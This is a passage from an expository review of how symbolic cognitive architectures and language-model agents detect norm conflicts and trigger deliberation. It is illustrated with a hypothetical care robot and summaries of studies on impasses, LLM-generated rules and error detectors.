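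The two frames call for different knowledge when something goes wrong. A duty-based agent has to know which duty matters more and how far it may compromise the other. A cost-based agent needs a suitable penalty and a way to notice when it is too low. The robot can measure how long a barrel delays it but has no comparable way to measure the cost of intruding on someone. Jones and Wray suggest that an agent might default to the duty frame when it does not know the cost of a violation. This seems right for the care robot's decision about disclosure. But the duty-based robot in the dilemma stayed where it was, and a robot that does nothing can harm a patient who needs her medicine.

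Relaxing the norm by one person at a time keeps the violation small, but it works here because the violations are alike. Each of the care robot's options breaks a different norm, so allowing it one violation would not determine which norm it should break.

### What makes the patrol robot think again

In the warehouse, a failed search triggers the second stage for the duty-based robot, and a rule that checks the finished plan triggers it for the cost-based robot. Neither robot starts the second stage because of a conflict between preferences. Soar may well do the replanning in a substate, where Laird and colleagues locate reasoning about reasoning, but whether the robot replans at all depends on the failed search or the plan check.

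The failed search is reliable but slow, because the robot recognises the problem only after it runs out of routes. If a line of crates cut the room in half, a person would see at once that someone had to fetch a forklift, but the robot would have to finish an exhaustive search first. Jones and Wray suggest adding knowledge that identifies impossible tasks sooner, but they have not yet done so.

The inspection can catch a violation in a plan that otherwise looks successful, which no impasse would do. It is also narrow, because its threshold of 4 comes from the consensus layout, so a robot with a penalty of 5 skips the replanning. In the dilemma layout, that robot would walk through people even if the move limit easily allowed the detour.

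Soar's chunking turns the patrol robot's planning into rules, so the robot can repeat a route without searching. The rules refer to particular grid cells, so they do not carry over to similar situations. Jones and Wray count this as a weakness, and it does limit efficiency. When the robot has just relaxed a norm, however, it is arguably a safeguard, because an exception made in one layout does not spread to others.

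The experiment uses one norm and one search method. Jones and Wray have not compared the robot's routes with the routes people would take, so the experiment shows how the frames change a plan but not which plan people would find acceptable.

### Conflicts that training did not cover

The prototypes made clear how much an agent needs to know to resolve a conflict. In Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, the researchers set the implementations aside and ask what any agent would need, whatever its design. They have in mind an agent with a trained policy, a learned way of choosing actions, that meets a conflict its training did not cover. They propose that it should:

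1. recognise that the conflict is new
2. work out what kind of conflict it is
3. look for relevant information that it would normally ignore
4. propose responses, evaluate them and select one
5. carry out the response and monitor whether it resolves the conflict.

The first step is the trigger, which Jones and colleagues compare to out-of-distribution detection, a test of whether a system's input differs from its training data. The agent has to make this check before it acts on its policy. Because the check would not depend on the policy being uncertain, it could stop an agent that was about to act confidently. But norms can also conflict in familiar situations, such as a refusal that a care robot may see every day. The robot would need a second trigger for conflicts that its training covered badly.

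The second step is to sort conflicts into three groups. In the first, the constraints contradict each other or appeal to values with no common measure. Designers can find many of these conflicts by examining the rules in advance. In the second, the constraints are consistent, but no available action satisfies them all, perhaps because there is too little time or because satisfying one constraint makes another impossible. In the third, the agent does not know enough about its situation, or the outcome depends on chance. The care robot's problem belongs to the second and third groups, since no option satisfies all its norms and it does not know how the patient feels about disclosure.

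The researchers identify seven kinds of knowledge such an agent needs, four about the world and three about the agent's other knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | What the care robot would need to know |
|---|---|
| Constraints and frames | How to treat confidentiality as a duty or as a cost, and how to switch between the two |
| Expressive preferences | That a disclosure is worse once the patient has asked for privacy |
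| Action affordances | That requesting a routine visit could bring the nurse without disclosing the refusal |
| Situation model | The current facts, including a new instruction about how long the medicine can wait |
| Information quality | That the pharmacy's record is more reliable than a visitor's remark |
| Conflict structure | Whether the problem is a lack of time, a contradiction or a missing fact |
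| Mitigation utility | Whether a possible response would actually help with this conflict |

Jones and colleagues then rated ten earlier approaches by other researchers against the list. None fully met the requirements for conflict structure or mitigation utility, so none could match its response to the kind of conflict. Jones and colleagues consider a system that manages its own goals the most promising starting point, perhaps combined with one that reasons from past cases. They also expect that an agent will often have to reformulate a new conflict before trying to solve it, for example by treating a duty as a cost.

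### What the naval simulations show

To illustrate the requirements, Jones and colleagues adapted scenarios from the Naval Postgraduate School in which an agent commands an uncrewed warship. They wrote the simulations in Python, so the results don't show how a Soar agent would perform. They also included no novelty detector and assumed the agent already had the relevant knowledge.

In the first scenario, a ship under urgent orders to return to base is 20 nautical miles from port when the crew discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard. The sailor is 5 to 15 miles behind the ship, which has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles. The researchers simulated this 1,000 times with policies that weigh the value of a rescue against the value of returning. Some policies balanced the two well overall but sometimes made the ship abandon the rescue and head for port after it had spotted the sailor.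 Most people would find that unacceptable, since they consider rescue a duty once they have seen the person in danger.

Under a different policy, the ship turns back early if it has not found the sailor but always completes the rescue once it has. This policy did nearly as well on both measures, partly because the researchers designed the scenario so that the ship could always save a sailor it had spotted. Keeping the duty might reduce performance more in other scenarios. Still, the result illustrates a norm that depends on whether the ship has seen the sailor, which a single fixed weight for rescues would not capture.

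In the second scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the warship can protect only one. The same duty applies to all four ships, so ranking duties does not help. A Soar agent whose rules supported each option equally would reach a tie. The simulated agent compares three strategies: going to the nearest ship, the ship that would bring the highest ransom, or the ship where its help would save the most ransom on average. Suppose the nearest ship would cost 40 in ransom and the warship has an 80% chance of saving it, which gives an expected saving of 32. The most valuable ship would cost 100, but the warship has only a 20% chance of saving it, so the expected saving is 20. A third ship, with a ransom of 70 and a 60% chance, gives an expected saving of 42, so the agent goes there.

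In 1,000 simulated attacks, the third strategy avoided the most ransom. This is unsurprising, because the researchers judged the strategies by the quantity it maximises. The simulation shows that the agent can act on four equal duties by recasting them as costs, but not that ransom is the right cost. A commander might care more about the crews.

In a variation, a memo from command reports that more merchant ships now carry water cannons, which can repel pirates. An agent that ignored the memo sometimes protected a ship that could have defended itself, and so avoided less ransom. Such an agent would have no reason to deliberate, since its old estimates would still clearly favor one option. Jones and colleagues add that the agent should trust the memo because of its source, and that a random post on social media should not have the same effect.

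In the last scenario, the warship has to stop a pirate attack but should also inspect an unidentified object that may drift out of reach. There are no results for this scenario, only a proposed solution in which the warship sends an aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon, deals with the pirates and comes back later. This is the most attractive kind of answer to a norm conflict, because the agent finds an action that largely satisfies both demands.

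The researchers did not ask people what they would do in any of these scenarios. They argue that the cases are simple enough for the relevance of the information to be obvious. That is fair for the water cannons but less convincing for the sailor, where people might disagree about how much risk to the ship is acceptable.

### Robots whose designers settled the conflicts

A designer can also rank the norms in advance, so that the robot never has to deliberate about them. *Social Navigation Using Soar* (Essabri, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, does this for a simulated robot that follows a person through an office. Soar sets the robot's maximum speed to 1 metre per second when it needs to catch up, and to a more comfortable 0.4 metres per second when it is near someone, in a crowd or at an intersection.

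Two of these norms can apply together. If the person is far ahead in a crowded area, one operator proposes speeding up and another proposes slowing down. Essabri wrote a table of preferences for every pair of operators, so no tie should arise. In this case, the table favours slowing down. Only seven of the 36 pairs formed by the nine operators can occur together, and all seven involve a crowd. Essabri acknowledges a limitation: the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of operators.

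On the full route, the Soar robot exceeded the comfortable speed for 4% of the time when it should have been going slowly. A robot with a fixed limit of 1 metre per second did so 64% of that time. The Soar robot stayed an average of 3.4 metres from the person, while one with a fixed limit of 0.4 metres per second fell 8.8 metres behind. These figures are averages of three simulated runs in which the robot had perfect information about where everyone was. The results suggest that a prior ranking works well when the designer can list all the conflicts.

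In another Delft thesis, Hajdas reviewed nine systems, each with a different architecture, but did not build or test an agent. The review does not include the work of Wray, Jones and Laird. Its only Soar system is a simulated home robot, described in *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory* (Van Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2017), that responds to requests for food using data about family members' health. The robot can obey, refuse or suggest a different food, and it picks the action with the highest utility score. Its builders counted a run as successful if the robot picked the highest-scoring action, which tests whether the program works but not whether the scores are right.

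Hajdas concludes that cognitive architectures are "conditionally suitable" for moral reasoning. They make an agent's decisions easier to trace, but the systems he reviewed handle only small, artificial tasks, and many do no better than existing programs without such an architecture. His review is a reasonable first survey, but he worked alone for ten weeks and did not check the original researchers' claims. One system he reviewed, built on the architecture ARCADIA, is relevant to what triggers deliberation. Its agent has to carry a green key to its base and resist picking up a forbidden yellow one. The agent does resist, but its programmers had specified in advance which actions conflict.

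## What happens to the trigger when the parts are learned

A Soar agent deliberates when its decision procedure fails and it reaches an impasse. A neural policy returns an action for every input and a language model returns text, so an agent that acts directly on their output never reaches an impasse. A designer who wants such an agent to deliberate has to add the trigger.

### An output for every input

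Suppose a neural policy controls the care robot. After the patient refuses, the policy scores leaving at 2.0, notifying the nurse at 1.9 and reminding the patient at 0.5. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, and the robot leaves. No part of the network detects that the choice was close. Similarly, numeric values in Soar remove ties however small the gap. If a broken camera sent random noise, the network would still produce three probabilities that add up to 1.

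A designer can write separate code that reads the probabilities and stops the robot when the top two are within, say, 0.1 of each other. That would work here but, like a margin between ACT-R's utilities, it would miss mistakes in which the wrong option has a clear lead.

A language model can at least output a statement of uncertainty, but the rest of the system treats that statement like any other text. The robot will carry on unless someone has written code that detects the statement and stops the action.

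### Asking a language model for a missing goal

One way to keep the trigger is to let a symbolic architecture control the agent and consult a language model when it lacks knowledge. Laird's group first tried this with a simulated office robot running on Soar. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent combined a language model's answers with human instruction, its own search and its interaction with the environment.

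Kirk, Wray and Laird (2023), in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*, compare three ways of getting knowledge out of a language model. A separate program can question the model in advance and store the answers for the agent, or it can have the model write knowledge straight into the agent's memory. They chose the third, in which the agent asks its own questions while it works, because those questions can then include details of its situation. Their agent distinguishes between a missing goal, a missing action and an unknown word, and uses a different question template for each.

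*Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called STARS, for "Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection", and tests it on a simulated one-armed robot that had to tidy a kitchen, store groceries and organise an office. For each object the robot needs a goal, such as the mug being in the cupboard with the door closed. A person used to supply these goals. With STARS, the agent proceeds as follows.

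1. It asks GPT-3 for a goal and collects several of the likeliest answers.
2. It simulates using each answer, checking whether it understands the words, can see the objects and can physically do what the answer implies. If a check fails, it tells the model why (it cannot see a cabinet, for example) and asks again.
3. It has GPT-4 choose the most reasonable of the remaining answers.
4. If a person is available, it asks them to confirm the goal with a yes or no.

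The table compares STARS with an earlier method that filled in a question template and took the most likely answer. The first two columns of results show how much of each task the robot completed without human help.

| Task | Template only | STARS | Answers the robot could not use | Words needed from a person for 100% completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% | Over 70% | 403 with template, 127 with STARS |
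| Store groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% | 58% | 92 with template, 44 with STARS |
| Organise office | 35.7% | 92.9% | 85% | 184 with template, 60 with STARS |

After learning with a person's help, the robot completed each task again without consulting the language model. The model had supplied only the goals. The robot had planned how to reach them itself, and Soar had turned that planning into rules.

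Most of the model's answers would have made the robot fail if it had acted on them, and the model did not flag them. The agent used its own knowledge of words, objects and actions to detect the problems. Current models would probably give far fewer unusable answers than GPT-3 did, but a better model would not remove the need for the last step. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 77.5% of the task even though every goal it used was at least reasonable. Some of the shortfall came from missing context, such as whether a mug on the table was dirty. When the researchers supplied that kind of context, completion rose to 92.5%. Other choices depend on the household, since some people keep cereal in a cupboard and others in a pantry.

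The checks also don't test whether an answer is ethical. If a language model told the care robot to notify the nurse, the answer would pass all three checks because the robot would understand the words, find the nurse and be able to speak to her. But notifying her would disclose the refusal. As with the cereal, only the person concerned can settle a question of consent, so the robot should ask the patient first, not the model.

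Kirk, Wray and Laird point out that many of the largest language models run as web services, which makes them slow and dependent on a connection. If the care robot asked such a service whether to tell the nurse about the refusal, it would already be disclosing the refusal to the company that runs the service. A hospital would need to run a model on its own machines or leave the patient out of the questions.

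### Letting the model settle a tie

Kirk and colleagues describe their trigger as a gap in the agent's knowledge and do not call it an impasse. *CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Soar's impasse explicitly. Its agent recommends films and local businesses. When Soar cannot choose, a program turns the contents of working memory into a question for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and turns the answer into a new Soar rule.

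In one example, a user has watched *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*. One rule suggests *Dune* because of its genre and another suggests *The Godfather* because of its rating, so the films tie. The question lists the user's history, the candidates and the reason for the impasse. It asks the model to work out what the user wants, choose one film, and give numbered reasons. The program then turns the reasons into the conditions of a rule and the choice into its action.

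Hu and colleagues measured how often an agent's top ten recommendations included the item the user chose next. On a standard set of film ratings, CogRec's recommendations included it 31.2% of the time, compared with 29.0% for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 5.1% for Soar alone. CogRec also led the language model by about two percentage points on the other two datasets. The comparison with Soar provides little evidence about impasses, because the Soar agent had about 20 handwritten rules and could not learn, whereas CogRec started with about 500 rules that the language model had written.

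Turning off rule learning provided a better test of the mechanism. The agent then kept consulting the language model at a high rate, while the complete version consulted it less and less before levelling off. Accuracy also fell almost to that of the language model alone, which is harder to explain because the agent could still ask the model at every impasse.

Fewer questions are a clear gain when recommending films, but for the care robot they would mean that the model's answers had become habits. CogRec forms those habits less carefully than ordinary chunking does. Soar can trace its own reasoning but not a language model's, so CogRec relies on the reasons the model gives. Those reasons may omit something that affected the answer or include something that did not.

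In the published example, the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk, and the rule it learns from this one recommendation covers every genre. The simplified rule that Hu and colleagues print only proposes a film whose genre the user likes. The tied films were already candidates, so proposing them again would not break the tie. The working version presumably adds a preference.

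Instructing the language model to make a definitive selection also recreates the original problem inside the impasse. Soar has stopped because it lacks a reason to choose, and the model will supply one whether or not it has enough information. Asked to choose between leaving and notifying the nurse, it would pick one without information about how the patient feels about disclosure. A designer should at least allow "ask the patient" as an answer. A more cautious design would use the model only to predict each action's outcome and let Soar's rules rate those outcomes. The hospital could then inspect the norms behind the choice, although the predictions might still be wrong.

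### Letting the model write the rules

A designer can also use a language model before the agent runs. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) had models translate a plain-language description of a class of problems into a partly formal specification that an existing reasoning system could use. A person normally does this translation. The impasse mechanism is unchanged, but the translation affects which operators the agent considers and so whether it reaches an impasse.

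In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) went further and had language models write complete Soar rules. One model, the generator, writes rules from a description of the task, using a library of Soar syntax and examples. Soar runs the rules. A second model, the critic, suggests improvements based on the record of the run, and the generator revises the rules. The system adds the best rules so far to the library as examples for the generator.

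They tested the method on water-jug puzzles. In one, an agent has to measure out 1 litre using a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug. It can fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, refill the small jug and top up the large one, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug. The generator produced working rules in more than 86% of cases. On average, the rules solved the puzzles in 1.98 times the smallest possible number of decision cycles, which would be about ten cycles for the puzzle above, where the shortest solution takes five. The baseline methods needed about a thousand times as many cycles as the rules did. With this feedback, some smaller language models did better than larger ones.

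These results are impressive for a single kind of puzzle, but they depend on Soar being able to run its rules and check whether a jug holds 1 litre. Ethics has no such test, so Soar cannot run a rule about confidentiality and check whether the rule was right.

The measure of success poses a more specific problem for the trigger. Yuan and colleagues prefer rules that need fewer decision cycles, and every impasse adds cycles. If one set of rules leaves two options tied and another ranks them arbitrarily, the second will usually finish sooner and is more likely to be kept in the library. This is harmless for water jugs, because a poor ranking shows up as extra pouring. In the care robot, the same process would tend to remove the ties that make the robot consider its patient's privacy. A designer would also have to reward rules for reaching an impasse in the right cases, and would need examples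 of those cases.

### Language models as intuition

In his 2024 proposal, Sun puts language models at the centre of CLARION. He considers using them for functions such as perception or conversation, but prefers to have them take over the whole implicit level. Separate models would handle action and reasoning, as separate subsystems do in CLARION.

The explicit level would prompt the models, check and correct their answers, and add to or replace those answers "when situations call for it". Sun compares the prompting to an inner dialogue. In the care robot, the explicit level might prompt the models for a response to the refusal, get "notify the nurse", check it against a confidentiality rule, and reject it.

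In CLARION, each level can guide the other throughout. Sun contrasts this with the "default-intervention" view of human thought, in which intuition supplies an answer and reasoning is used only to correct it. CLARION's approach suits an ethical agent because the explicit level could check every answer, not only those that seem doubtful. But the check can find only what its rules cover, and Sun does not specify what signal the agent would use to recognise that a situation needs more than that check.

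CLARION's existing signals do not carry over easily to a language model, because a single answer has no alternatives to compare it with and its relative strength is always 1. The designer could ask the model ten times and count the answers. If six answers are to leave, three to notify and one to remind, the relative strength of leaving is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5 that CLARION used for puzzle solving. This at least reveals disagreement. However, a model that leaves the patient's privacy out of one answer may leave it out of all ten, and the robot would treat the agreement as certainty.

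Sun proposes a design but does not measure how well it works. Fan and Lan list LLM-ACTR, which joins a language model to ACT-R, among the few systems that explicitly connect an older architecture with language models. Such a combination cannot inherit a tie impasse, because ACT-R has none. It could also weaken the nearest substitute, a failed memory retrieval. If a language model replaced declarative memory, a query about how long a medicine can safely be delayed would almost always return a figure, right or wrong, so the rule that responds to a failed retrieval would rarely fire.

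The same concern applies to Soar. Laird, Wray and colleagues have explored adding a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as a learning and memory component that trains on the agent's experience as it happens. This component would need a way to signal that it has no answer.

### Learning how far to trust the rules

In all these designs, a person decides how the symbolic and learned parts share control. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, a 2023 workshop paper, instead describes an agent that learns from reward how much weight to give to moral rules and to cost-benefit reasoning. A large online experiment on how people learn to make moral decisions supported the model's predictions, and the paper suggests that the approach could make AI decisions safer.

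A simple example with the care robot shows how such an arbiter can go wrong. Suppose following rules and weighing costs both start with a value of 0.5, and the robot updates these values with ACT-R's formula at a learning rate of 0.2, ignoring the delay before the reward. It follows the confidentiality rule, a patient misses a critical dose, and the reward is −1. The value of following rules falls to 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The next time a patient refuses medicine, the robot leans towards weighing costs, even if the medicine is only a vitamin and the patient has asked for privacy.

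A designer could let the arbiter take the situation into account, so that it learned to give more weight to rules for vitamins and to calculation for critical doses. But the arbiter is itself learned, and it returns a weight for every case. It might weight the two methods equally when they disagree most, and the agent would then blend them or choose between them without stopping to find out more. The experiment shows that people learn from the results of their moral choices in a similar way, though they may not learn the right lesson.

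### Learning when to stop

A system can learn the trigger itself instead of the balance. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) surveys detectors that check another model's output for signs of error and prompt a second look. Some are networks trained to predict that model's mistakes. Others compare the answers of several models trained on the same task, or check an answer against rules about which outputs can occur together. A critic also describes the problem in words, which the original model can use to revise its answer.

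In one Sudoku system, a network fills in the grid, a second network marks the entries that look wrong, and a symbolic solver corrects them. The developers could train the second network on faulty solutions they generated themselves. Reliable examples of wrongly disclosed refusals would be much harder to generate, because people would first have to agree on which disclosures were wrong.

A detector can be useful without being very accurate. Shakarian cites a system that translates mathematical problems into equations and calls a more powerful language model when it detects a possible mistake. Only 48.8% of its alarms pointed to real errors, yet 87.7% of the final answers were right. A false alarm just used some extra computation. A similar rate of false alarms could be acceptable in the care robot, since pausing over an ordinary refusal usually does little harm. But the 48.8% figure doesn't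 measure how often the detector misses a real problem, which matters more for an ethical agent.

Detecting an error also helps only if the second attempt is better than the first. Shakarian cites a mathematical result showing that even an accurate error detector may not improve a classifier's overall accuracy, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not identify the right one. He finds very little work on deciding how much effort a problem deserves, which people do constantly when they judge whether a problem is solvable and worth pursuing.

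Designers can use other signals to trigger deliberation. One is the model's confidence, which calibration adjusts so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This makes a confidence threshold meaningful for cases like those used in the adjustment. Another is novelty detection, which Jones and colleagues call for. Some language models set the length of their own reasoning, so the trigger is inside the trained network, and a designer cannot simply read off what makes the model reason for longer.

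### A review of 42 systems

Fan and Lan examined how many of the older architectures' mechanisms appear in modern agents. They compared ten architectures, including Soar, ACT-R, CLARION and LIDA, with eight agent runtimes (general software for running language-model agents) and 42 specialised systems. They closed their collection on 26 July 2026.

They described each mechanism by the information it uses, what controls it, what triggers it, what it keeps, how it fails, how it learns and how it manages resources. They then gave each match between an old mechanism and a modern one two codes. The E code gives the kind of relationship, from E1 (the modern source names the older architecture as its model) to E4 (the two only resemble each other), and the D code gives the depth.

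- D0: the two share only an idea.
- D1: the modern system offers a similar operation.
- D2: it also stores the relevant information explicitly.
- D3: a trigger carries out the mechanism automatically.
- D4: experience changes how the mechanism works in future.

For Soar, Fan and Lan looked for a system that labels the type of failure, works on it in a protected workspace, returns a result of a defined type, and stores a new rule along with the conditions under which it is safe to reuse. They found most of these parts in separate systems.

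| Part of Soar's mechanism | Closest match | What the system does | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed impasse | PALADIN | Classifies a tool error and looks up a way to recover | E3, D3 |
| Protected workspace | Shepherd | Copies, rewinds and replays a recorded run | E2, D3 |
| Typed result | None | | |
| Safe compilation | AgentHER, Reflexion | Use failed attempts to change later behaviour, but not by compiling a resolved impasse | E3, D4 |

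No system Fan and Lan reviewed joins all four. They explain that this separation matters because a recovery generated outside a protected workspace can change the agent's situation before anything has confirmed the diagnosis, and a lesson stored without its conditions can resurface where it does not apply. Many agents also store their lessons as ordinary sentences, whose meaning depends on how a model interprets them next time. The lesson "Respect refusals" might stop the care robot from pressuring a patient one day and from fetching urgent help another.

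PALADIN's trigger responds only to tool errors, a limitation that the codes do not show. A message that reaches the nurse correctly produces no error, so the trigger does not fire even if the patient objects.

Other systems in the review use uncertainty as the trigger. When uncertain, KnowNo asks for help, while others use a tool, explore further or stop. Fan and Lan rate these systems at D3, so they accept that learned agents can have working triggers. But they object that each signal stays within one part of the system. Doubt about a fact in memory, for example, does not affect the decision to act on it.

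The finding that no system joins all four parts is tentative. The codes are provisional and come from a single coder. Fan and Lan checked them in a second, deliberately critical pass and prepared the evidence for someone else to recode, but they report no agreement between independent coders. They also do not claim that their search found every relevant system, and an apparent gap can easily turn out to be mistaken. Of the six combinations of mechanisms that first seemed to be missing from modern agents, they later found one in a system called GraSP.

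CogRec nearly closes the gap for Soar. It appeared seven months before the cut-off date but is not in the collection. Because it runs on Soar, it has a typed impasse, and its conversion program produces a result with defined conditions and a defined action. Soar also creates a substate at each impasse, although Hu and colleagues describe no reasoning in it. CogRec lacks safe compilation because the conditions of its new rules come from a language model's explanation, so Fan and Lan's conclusion still holds on that narrower point.

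The review does not claim that joining the four parts would improve an agent, and Fan and Lan propose experiments to find out. In their proposed design, the language model can only propose an action, and a separate governor decides whether to authorise it. This would make an impasse possible again. If the model proposed notifying the nurse and the governor had no grounds to allow or forbid it, the robot could open a protected workspace and find out whether the patient objects before sending the message.

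## Which moral problems an impasse catches and which it misses

An impasse in Soar signals that an agent's knowledge is missing or contradictory, but never that it is mistaken. An agent whose rules settle a moral question wrongly will therefore act without pausing. The governor in Fan and Lan's proposed design would fail in the same way if its rules wrongly authorised a message.

Soar's decision procedure uses only the preferences that the rules have created. Suppose one hospital's robot ranks notifying the nurse above leaving because the patient has agreed to it, and another hospital's robot has the same ranking because a programmer falsely assumed that patients never mind. The preferences are identical, so neither robot reaches an impasse and both notify the nurse at once. The decision procedure cannot detect the false assumption because the preferences don't include the reasons behind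 them.

A mistake can still cause an impasse indirectly. If a mistaken rule contradicts another rule, Soar may reach an impasse, but the impasse does not show which rule is wrong. If the mistake leads the agent into a situation that its rules do not cover, the impasse occurs only after the mistake has had some effect.

### Evidence from a prism and a light

An impasse can come too late to help much, as it did for Robo-Soar, a robot arm controlled by Soar. Robo-Soar had learned to pick up cubes, which its gripper could hold in two orientations. Laird and colleagues then gave it a triangular prism, which it could lift only by closing the gripper on the vertical faces. It applied the rules it had learned from cubes and reached no impasse until the attempt was over, when the gripper was closed and empty.

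A person could advise the robot to open the gripper, but its lookahead would then predict that approaching the block the same way would work. Its internal model of the action left out the prism's orientation, as did its rules. Without more knowledge, the robot would have repeated the attempt indefinitely.

In *Knowledge-directed Adaptation in Multi-level Agents*, Laird, Pearson and Huffman describe a more successful recovery by IMPROV, a Soar system that corrects an agent's mistakes. An instructor tells the agent to turn on a light by pushing a red button, and the agent wrongly concludes that any button on the same table will do. When it later pushes a green one, the light stays off and no rule proposes a next step. IMPROV treats this as a sign of error, tries other plans until one works, and compares the successful plan with the failed one. It may still draw the wrong lesson, for example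 that the button's position matters rather than its colour.

Both systems handled simple tasks that did not involve ethics, but they show that mistaken knowledge can pass through Soar's decision procedure unnoticed. Applying this to the care robot is an argument by analogy, but the robot would probably find its mistakes harder to notice than a light that stays off, because a patient may never learn that the nurse knows about her refusal.

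No agent can detect all its mistakes from the inside, and people who are confidently wrong do not stop to think either. This is a reason not to make impasses the only trigger for deliberation. A designer can also make the robot stop when an action is irreversible or the stakes are high, however clear its preferences are.

### Four versions of the same refusal

Suppose the patient refuses a medicine that can be delayed by only thirty minutes. The robot does not know whether she would mind the nurse knowing, but it could ask her, so it should pause in each of the following versions of the case. The versions differ only in the robot's rules, perception and learning.

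**The norms clash.** A rule has already ruled out giving another reminder. The health rule ranks notifying the nurse above leaving, and the privacy rule ranks them the other way. Soar eliminates both options and reaches a conflict impasse. In ACT-R, a rule for each action matches, and ACT-R fires the one with the higher utility after noise is added. CLARION picks between the recommended actions, unless its designer has set the supervisor to withhold a conclusion when a competing one is nearly as strong.

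**The privacy norm is missing.** The designer forgot it, so only the health rule compares the options. Soar notifies the nurse at once. ACT-R and CLARION may choose either action, but privacy doesn't affect the choice. If notifying is CLARION's only conclusion, its relative strength is 1, so it would pass even the threshold for close rivals.

Missing knowledge therefore causes an impasse only if the remaining knowledge does not settle the choice. If the medicine were a vitamin, the health rule might not apply, and Soar would reach a tie. Even then, deliberation might not break the tie. If the robot rates each imagined outcome by the number of norms it breaks, and privacy is not one of those norms, both options score 0.

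**The perception model misses the refusal.** The patient turns her head away and murmurs "not now", but a learned model labels this "did not hear". Both of the robot's norms apply only to refusals, so no rule rejects another reminder. A rule for patients who did not hear proposes another reminder, and Soar selects it because it is the only candidate. ACT-R's reminder rule fires for the same reason. CLARION's explicit rules fail too. Its network might avoid the reminder if it had learned from similar gestures, which would improve the robot's action without making it deliberate.

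A designer could let the perception model return "unclear" and give the robot no rule that acts on that label. Soar would then reach a state no-change impasse. This would help with doubtful labels, but not with wrong labels that the model assigns with high confidence.

**Learned scores settle the choice.** No symbolic rule compares the two options, but the robot has learned values of 0.8 for notifying and 0.3 for leaving from rewards that measured only whether patients took their medicine. In Soar, numeric preferences prevent a tie. ACT-R and CLARION routinely choose by learned numbers. If CLARION's supervisor treated these values as the strengths of two conclusions, notifying would have a relative strength of 0.8 / 1.1, or 0.73, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the supervisor would not intervene.

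| Version | Soar | ACT-R | CLARION |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norms clash | Reaches a conflict impasse and deliberates | Picks an action by utility and noise | Picks an action, unless the supervisor holds back close rivals |
| The privacy norm is missing | Notifies the nurse | Picks an action without regard to privacy | Picks an action without regard to privacy |
| Perception misses the refusal | Reminds her again | Reminds her again | Reminds her again, unless its network has learned not to |
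| Learned scores settle the choice | Picks an action using the scores | Picks an action by utility and noise | Picks an action using the network's values |

These entries follow from the architectures' published procedures and the example's setup. Nobody has run this comparison on a robot. A designer could change the results by adding a check for norm conflicts to ACT-R or removing the numeric preferences from Soar.

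An impasse in Soar is most useful for clashes that designers did not foresee, for example when rules from two departments of the hospital apply to the same patient for the first time. Designers can find many contradictions in advance, so clashes may look like the easiest of the four problems to prevent, but Jones and colleagues explain that nobody can anticipate every way in which constraints will interact with a situation.

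### What an explicit trigger offers

When an impasse does arise, the robot's rules can identify its specific cause by reading the impasse type and the tied operators in the substate, as the Soar tutorial shows. They can then begin with the options in dispute.

*Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint* (2026) defends a similar idea, which it calls typed abstention. An agent can decline to act for three reasons, each of which needs its own remedy, and a single score cannot represent the difference. For instance, a confidence of 0.3 could mean the care robot has no suitable action or that it has three equally good ones. It should look for new options if it has no suitable one, and compare the existing ones if it has three.

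The type of impasse also determines what kind of result can end it. According to the Soar manual, a substate can resolve a tie by making one option better than the others, but to resolve a conflict it has to require an option or eliminate the alternatives. No additional preference can resolve a constraint failure, so the agent has to make one of the clashing preferences disappear.

Asking the patient could resolve the conflict if the health rule requires the care robot to notify the nurse and the privacy rule prohibits it without her consent. If she agrees, the privacy rule no longer matches, so the prohibition disappears. The designer still has to supply the rule that proposes asking and make sure the robot accepts a refusal.

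The substate's record of the impasse is also useful to people, but it can be incomplete. If a conflict and a constraint failure are both present, Soar reports only the constraint failure, so a list of past impasses may leave out some disagreements among the norms. The record also disappears with the substate, and Soar's episodic memory does not preserve it, because each episode, according to Laird, is a snapshot of the topstate. The separate log that the hospital needs should therefore include the type of impasse, the options and the deciding reason.

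Soar also treats its own failure to decide as the signal that a case is difficult, so it needs no separate component to judge difficulty and no training examples of hard moral cases. The drawback is that an impasse depends on the robot's own rules, whereas a separate judge might disagree with them. Few current agents have even this ability, since Fan and Lan found no language agent that combined a typed impasse with a protected workspace.

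### Keeping norms out of the calculation

One remedy is to keep prohibitions symbolic, so that the robot cannot trade them against other benefits. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compared both approaches in a simulation. A rescue vehicle must reach an assigned victim before a deadline, but it may meet other victims on the way. Entering a hazardous area violates a norm and costs extra time. One agent chooses its detours by calculating

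U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carried − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Taking another victim on board adds 50, so if nothing else changes, the agent accepts the detour whenever the added hazard and time come to less than 50. Another agent treats the norm as a constraint. Before each step, it checks whether a different action would avoid the hazard, and if so, takes it.

In Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' illustrative example, the vehicle passes near Sheila on its way to rescue John. The agent that only calculates utility crosses hazards to save Sheila, and John's deadline expires. An agent that also applies the constraint takes a safe route to Sheila, but John's deadline still expires. The calculation covers only the time until Sheila is on board, so it omits John's later deadline. Another agent rejects any detour that would make it too late for John. It saves him first and then rescues a third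 victim, Max.

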